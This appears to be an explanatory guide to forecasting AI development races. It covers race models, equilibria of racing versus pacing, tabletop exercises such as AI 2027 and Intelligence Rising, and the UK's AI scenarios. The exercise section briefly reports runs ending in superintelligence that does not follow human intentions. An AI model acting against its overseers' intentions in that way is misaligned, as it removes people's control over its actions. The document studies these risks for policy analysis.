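The averages differ from the fixed-behaviour forecast by only about two months and five points, because that forecast's errors for two and four developers partly cancel. The forecaster should publish the separate rows along with the averages, because the rows show a 30 percent chance of a takeoff period longer than two years, which the fixed-behaviour forecast misses completely.

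A forecaster should run the model separately for each possible number of developers, then average the resulting probabilities. Running it once with the average number of developers, 2.9, gives about 19 months instead of 20.2. Averaging cumulative hazards instead of probabilities is also wrong, though it makes little difference here. If the risk is equally likely to be 6 percent or 75 percent, averaging hazards gives 52 percent instead of the correct 40.5 percent.

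The weights also have to describe a future change in the number of developers, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three developers would race at the assumed speed. If the forecaster is unsure how many developers are competing today, the contest strength needs refitting for each possible number. Gan's formula gives about 12.9 percent a month for two developers and 5.6 percent for four, compared with 7.5 percent for three. Every row then returns to 18 months and 75 percent, because today's speed is the same however we count the competitors.

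The forecast depends on how a model assigns hazard to developers as well as on how many developers there are. The table is based on the assumption that a new developer shares the existing hazard with the others. If each developer brings its own hazard instead, Gan's formulas give about 20 months and a 56 percent risk for two developers, and about 19 months and an 83 percent risk for four. With the same weights, the averages are 18.8 months and 71 percent. The average risk is almost the same as in the table, but the dates are much closer together. A forecaster who finds the two assumptions equally plausible would report about 19.5 months and 70 percent.

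The forecaster should also assign weights to parameter values. With three developers, halving the strength of the contest gives 29.4 months and 49 percent, and doubling it gives 14.6 months and 81 percent. Weights of 25 percent on each of these and 50 percent on Gan's value give averages of 20 months and 70 percent. The spread is about as large as the spread from varying the number of developers. The forecaster should choose these weights separately for each structure, since a contest between two developers may be stronger than one among four.

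Most of these weights will be judgments, so readers need to be able to substitute their own. In the first table, moving ten points of weight from the two-developer case to the four-developer case shortens the average takeoff by 1.3 months and raises the risk by nearly three points.

### When a model has two equilibria

Some race models produce two results from the same inputs. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, the probability of catastrophe within the first time unit is 59 percent if both developers race and zero if both pace.

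A path halfway between, with both developers at three quarters of full speed, would be a poor forecast. Safety advances at only half of full speed in this example, so the developers would still outpace it from the start and face the same 59 percent. They also wouldn't stay on that path, because a developer does better at full speed if its rival is going to create the full hazard anyway.

The forecaster should publish separate forecasts for racing and pacing, and state how likely each scenario is. With a 70 percent chance of racing, the overall risk is 41 percent. A reader who sees only that total can't tell that nearly all of the danger depends on whether developers race or pace, which a government may be able to influence.

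Each condition should be specific enough for outsiders to check, such as "if auditors confirm by June 2027 that all five main US developers have kept research below a stated share of compute for three months" rather than "if developers coordinate."

A forecast may need separate conditions for foreign rivals. AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could tighten its limit on risk if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. The group also expects American pacing to slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. A forecast that assumes American pacing but keeps China's rate of progress unchanged would leave out this effect.

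A conditional forecast doesn't measure the effect of meeting its condition. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 60 percent risk, or fairly safe, with a 10 percent risk, and that a pacing agreement would halve the risk in either case. Developers sign the agreement 80 percent of the time if AI is very dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it is fairly safe. The risk is then 25 percent if they sign and 20 percent if they don't. The agreement looks harmful because developers mostly sign when AI is very dangerous. To estimate the agreement's effect, a forecaster has to compare the risk with and without it at the same level of danger.

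### Evidence for racing or pacing

Some evidence can change a forecaster's view of which equilibria exist. A higher hazard and faster safety research both favour pacing. But Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard grows in proportion to how far developers are ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as developers can.

While both equilibria exist, the useful evidence is about what developers expect of each other. IFP reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Suppose a forecaster gives pacing a 20 percent chance and thinks such a call is 90 percent likely if developers are going to pace and 70 percent likely if they aren't. After the call, the forecaster's estimate of the chance of pacing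 should rise only to 24 percent.

Suppose auditors confirmed that two rivals had each postponed a large training run on condition that the other did. The forecaster might think this 60 percent likely if developers were heading towards pacing and 10 percent likely if they were heading towards racing. The estimated chance of pacing would then rise from 20 to 60 percent. Progress on verification between countries would also be evidence. IFP wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. If a year passes with many speeches and no verification, the forecaster should raise the probability of racing.

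### What tabletop exercises are good for

To write a race model, a forecaster needs a list of possible moves and some idea of what each player wants. For some questions, forecasters have neither. Nobody knows, for example, what a government would do on the day a company told officials it had built AGI. A tabletop exercise, in which people play the companies and governments while a facilitator decides the results of their actions, can suggest moves that a modeller would have left out.

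The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. The exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Play starts at the point in the AI 2027 scenario when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI, a role that began with rolling dice. Each 30-minute round represented a few months.

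Most runs end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some runs but not others. Cyberattacks happen in every run. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have ended in a world war.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games of a similar exercise called Intelligence Rising. Two teams usually play states and two play technology companies. In each turn, every team commits to its actions before learning what the others have chosen. Several patterns recurred that the usual race models leave out:

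- Players very often stole trained models or research secrets, and the victims often found out only near the end.
- Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally.
- Companies usually lined up with their own country's government, and the bloc that was losing often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.

A modeller could let a trailing developer copy the leader's AI model, or could separate the safety effort a company announces from the effort it actually makes.

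Exercises can also show which beliefs drive people's choices. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would keep a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. In a race model, these are disagreements about the value of winning and the harm a catastrophe would cause, so a forecaster should vary both.

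### Why the outcomes aren't probabilities

If 3 of 30 runs ended in world war, that wouldn't establish a 10 percent chance of one. Even if the runs were independent samples of the future, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would stretch from about 2 to 27 percent. But they are samples of what particular people do under rules that somebody designed, and adding more runs with the same rules and similar players wouldn't make them samples of the future.

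Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about this problem. The three facilitators had helped design Intelligence Rising, ran the games, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote up the lessons. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Dice settled some events. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and all five conference games took place at meetings of the Effective Altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common. The designers had also deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected, partly to convince players that it could. (The faster pace later turned out to be surprisingly accurate.)

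The choice of roles also limits the possible outcomes, because a developer without a role can't win however often people play. The game gave the leading roles to companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treated start-ups as occasional shocks, although start-ups went on to build many of the best systems.

### Using written scenarios

A written scenario needs no players, is easier to share, and works well for finding gaps in a proposal. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and finds that many proposals fail at this stage. For instance, someone writing about a pause by all developers has to decide who notices a secret training run and what happens next, which the proposal may not specify.

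Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners who rely on a single scenario are more likely to anchor on it, so that their first estimate of a risk shapes all later ones.

The UK government's AI Scenarios 2030 has five scenarios. For the original set, in 2023, the team combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which made 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The 2026 update uses broadly the same method with six uncertainties. Because the experts chose for variety, giving each scenario a 20 percent chance would be a mistake. The UK government doesn't assign likelihoods, and it says that the future could mix several scenarios or move from one to another.

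The scenarios are most useful to a race modeller as examples of different competitive structures. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market. In Take-Off, the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with their government, China has nationalised its AI sector, and the two sides neglect safety in an arms race. An official testing a compulsory three-month safety review can ask who would gain from the delay in each scenario, which could be dozens of foreign competitors, one domestic rival or a hostile state.

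The only scenario in which AI takes off also has the least international cooperation. The set has no scenario with both a takeoff and good cooperation to compare it with, so the same official shouldn't conclude that rapid progress requires a race.

The UK government suggests asking what one would need to measure to know which future is approaching. Forecasters can use the answers as conditions for their forecasts. After identifying a possible move through an exercise or scenario, they can return to equations to estimate the size of its effect.

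### Common errors

A forecaster who starts from a trend can easily **count competition twice**. If spending grew by 50 percent a year while developers were racing, that figure already includes the effect of the race, and adding another 10 percent "for competition" counts it again. The forecaster can check for this by setting the race term to zero. The forecast should then describe an industry without competition, which in Gan's model takes 55 months instead of 18. If the forecast returns to the historical trend, the forecaster has counted competition twice.

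Forecasts that assume perfect rationality tend to contain sudden jumps. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, developers may race at a hazard of 0.99 but have no racing equilibrium at 1.01. Real managers can't measure the hazard that precisely, and people in the race experiment changed their behaviour far less than theory predicted. A forecaster can therefore let the chance of racing fall gradually around the threshold. Using only one number for the danger is another sign that a model assumes perfect rationality, because it treats developers as knowing the true risk.

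When a forecaster fits a parameter to the result it is meant to explain, the output matches an input exactly, as Gan's 18 months does. The forecaster can test the model by keeping the fitted value and changing another input. For example, if the takeoff period at a 50 percent research share is 36 months instead of 18 and the contest strength stays the same, the model predicts that the developers will choose a 33 percent share and take 39 months. This prediction could be wrong, whereas refitting the contest strength would give 50 percent and 36 months even if the model were wrong.

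Forecasters who model the industry as two players, a leader and a follower, usually discuss five companies in the text. Reducing the industry to two players can reverse a result, such as whether rivals slow down when one developer does in Gan's model. A quick test is to add a third player and check whether the result changes direction.

**False precision** is the hardest mistake to avoid, because a model can give any number of decimal places. Gan's contest strength would be 6.1 percent a month if racing developers spent 25 percent of their compute on research, and 8.2 percent if they spent 75 percent. In market terms, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds by 2.1 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. Nobody can measure the value of a lead accurately enough to distinguish these cases, yet the takeoff period is 22 months in the first and 16 in the second. The starting figures of 18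 months and 75 percent are also only illustrations. A forecaster should round the 20.2 months to "a little under two years" and give a wide range.

### The case for leaving responses out

Some forecasters would rather leave strategic responses out until someone can estimate them. They can point out that a race model has many parameters that nobody has measured, so its builder can produce almost any date. Gan, for example, gets takeoff periods ranging from 14.6 to 69 months from one starting scenario. A forecast that assumes fixed behaviour is also easier to understand and to score afterwards, whereas nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met. And modelling a response in the wrong direction can make a forecast less accurate than leaving the response out.

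Leaving out rivals' responses means assuming they are zero, which can bias a forecast even when the forecaster doesn't know which way rivals will respond. In the earlier spending example, a developer's extra $10 billion raises the total by $20 billion if its rival matches and by $6.7 billion if its rival retreats. A forecaster who has no idea which will happen, and gives them equal chances, should expect an increase of $13.3 billion. Assuming no response gives $10 billion, which is too low because matching adds more than retreating takes away.

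The better argument for leaving rivals' responses out of a forecast is that they sometimes don't affect the decision. If every developer had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, Gan's formulas give a risk of 46 percent with speed fixed and 54 percent after developers respond. Both are well below 75 percent, so an official deciding whether the rule is worth having may not need to know which is right, though an official who has promised to get the risk below 50 percent would need to know.

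When a rival's response matters but nobody can estimate it, the forecaster can publish a forecast that assumes fixed behaviour, label it as such, and show it beside forecasts where the rival matches or retreats. Lucas's critique applies mainly to changes such as a new law, so a trend line is usually enough to forecast next quarter's spending.

### A checklist for someone else's forecast

1. Which inputs do developers choose, and would they choose differently if a rival sped up or stopped?
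2. Does the starting trend or scenario already include competition?
3. How many developers are there, what do they want, and what happens to the answer if one enters or leaves?
4. Which results did the forecaster use to fit the model, and does it predict anything else?
5. Is there more than one equilibrium? If so, does the forecast give a separate result for each, with conditions that outsiders can check?
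6. Do developers in the model know things that real ones don't, such as the true risk or a rival's secret progress?
7. Are the weights visible, and does a reasonable change in them alter the decision?
8. Do any of the probabilities come from counting scenarios or runs of an exercise?
9. Is the range at least as wide as the disagreement about the inputs?
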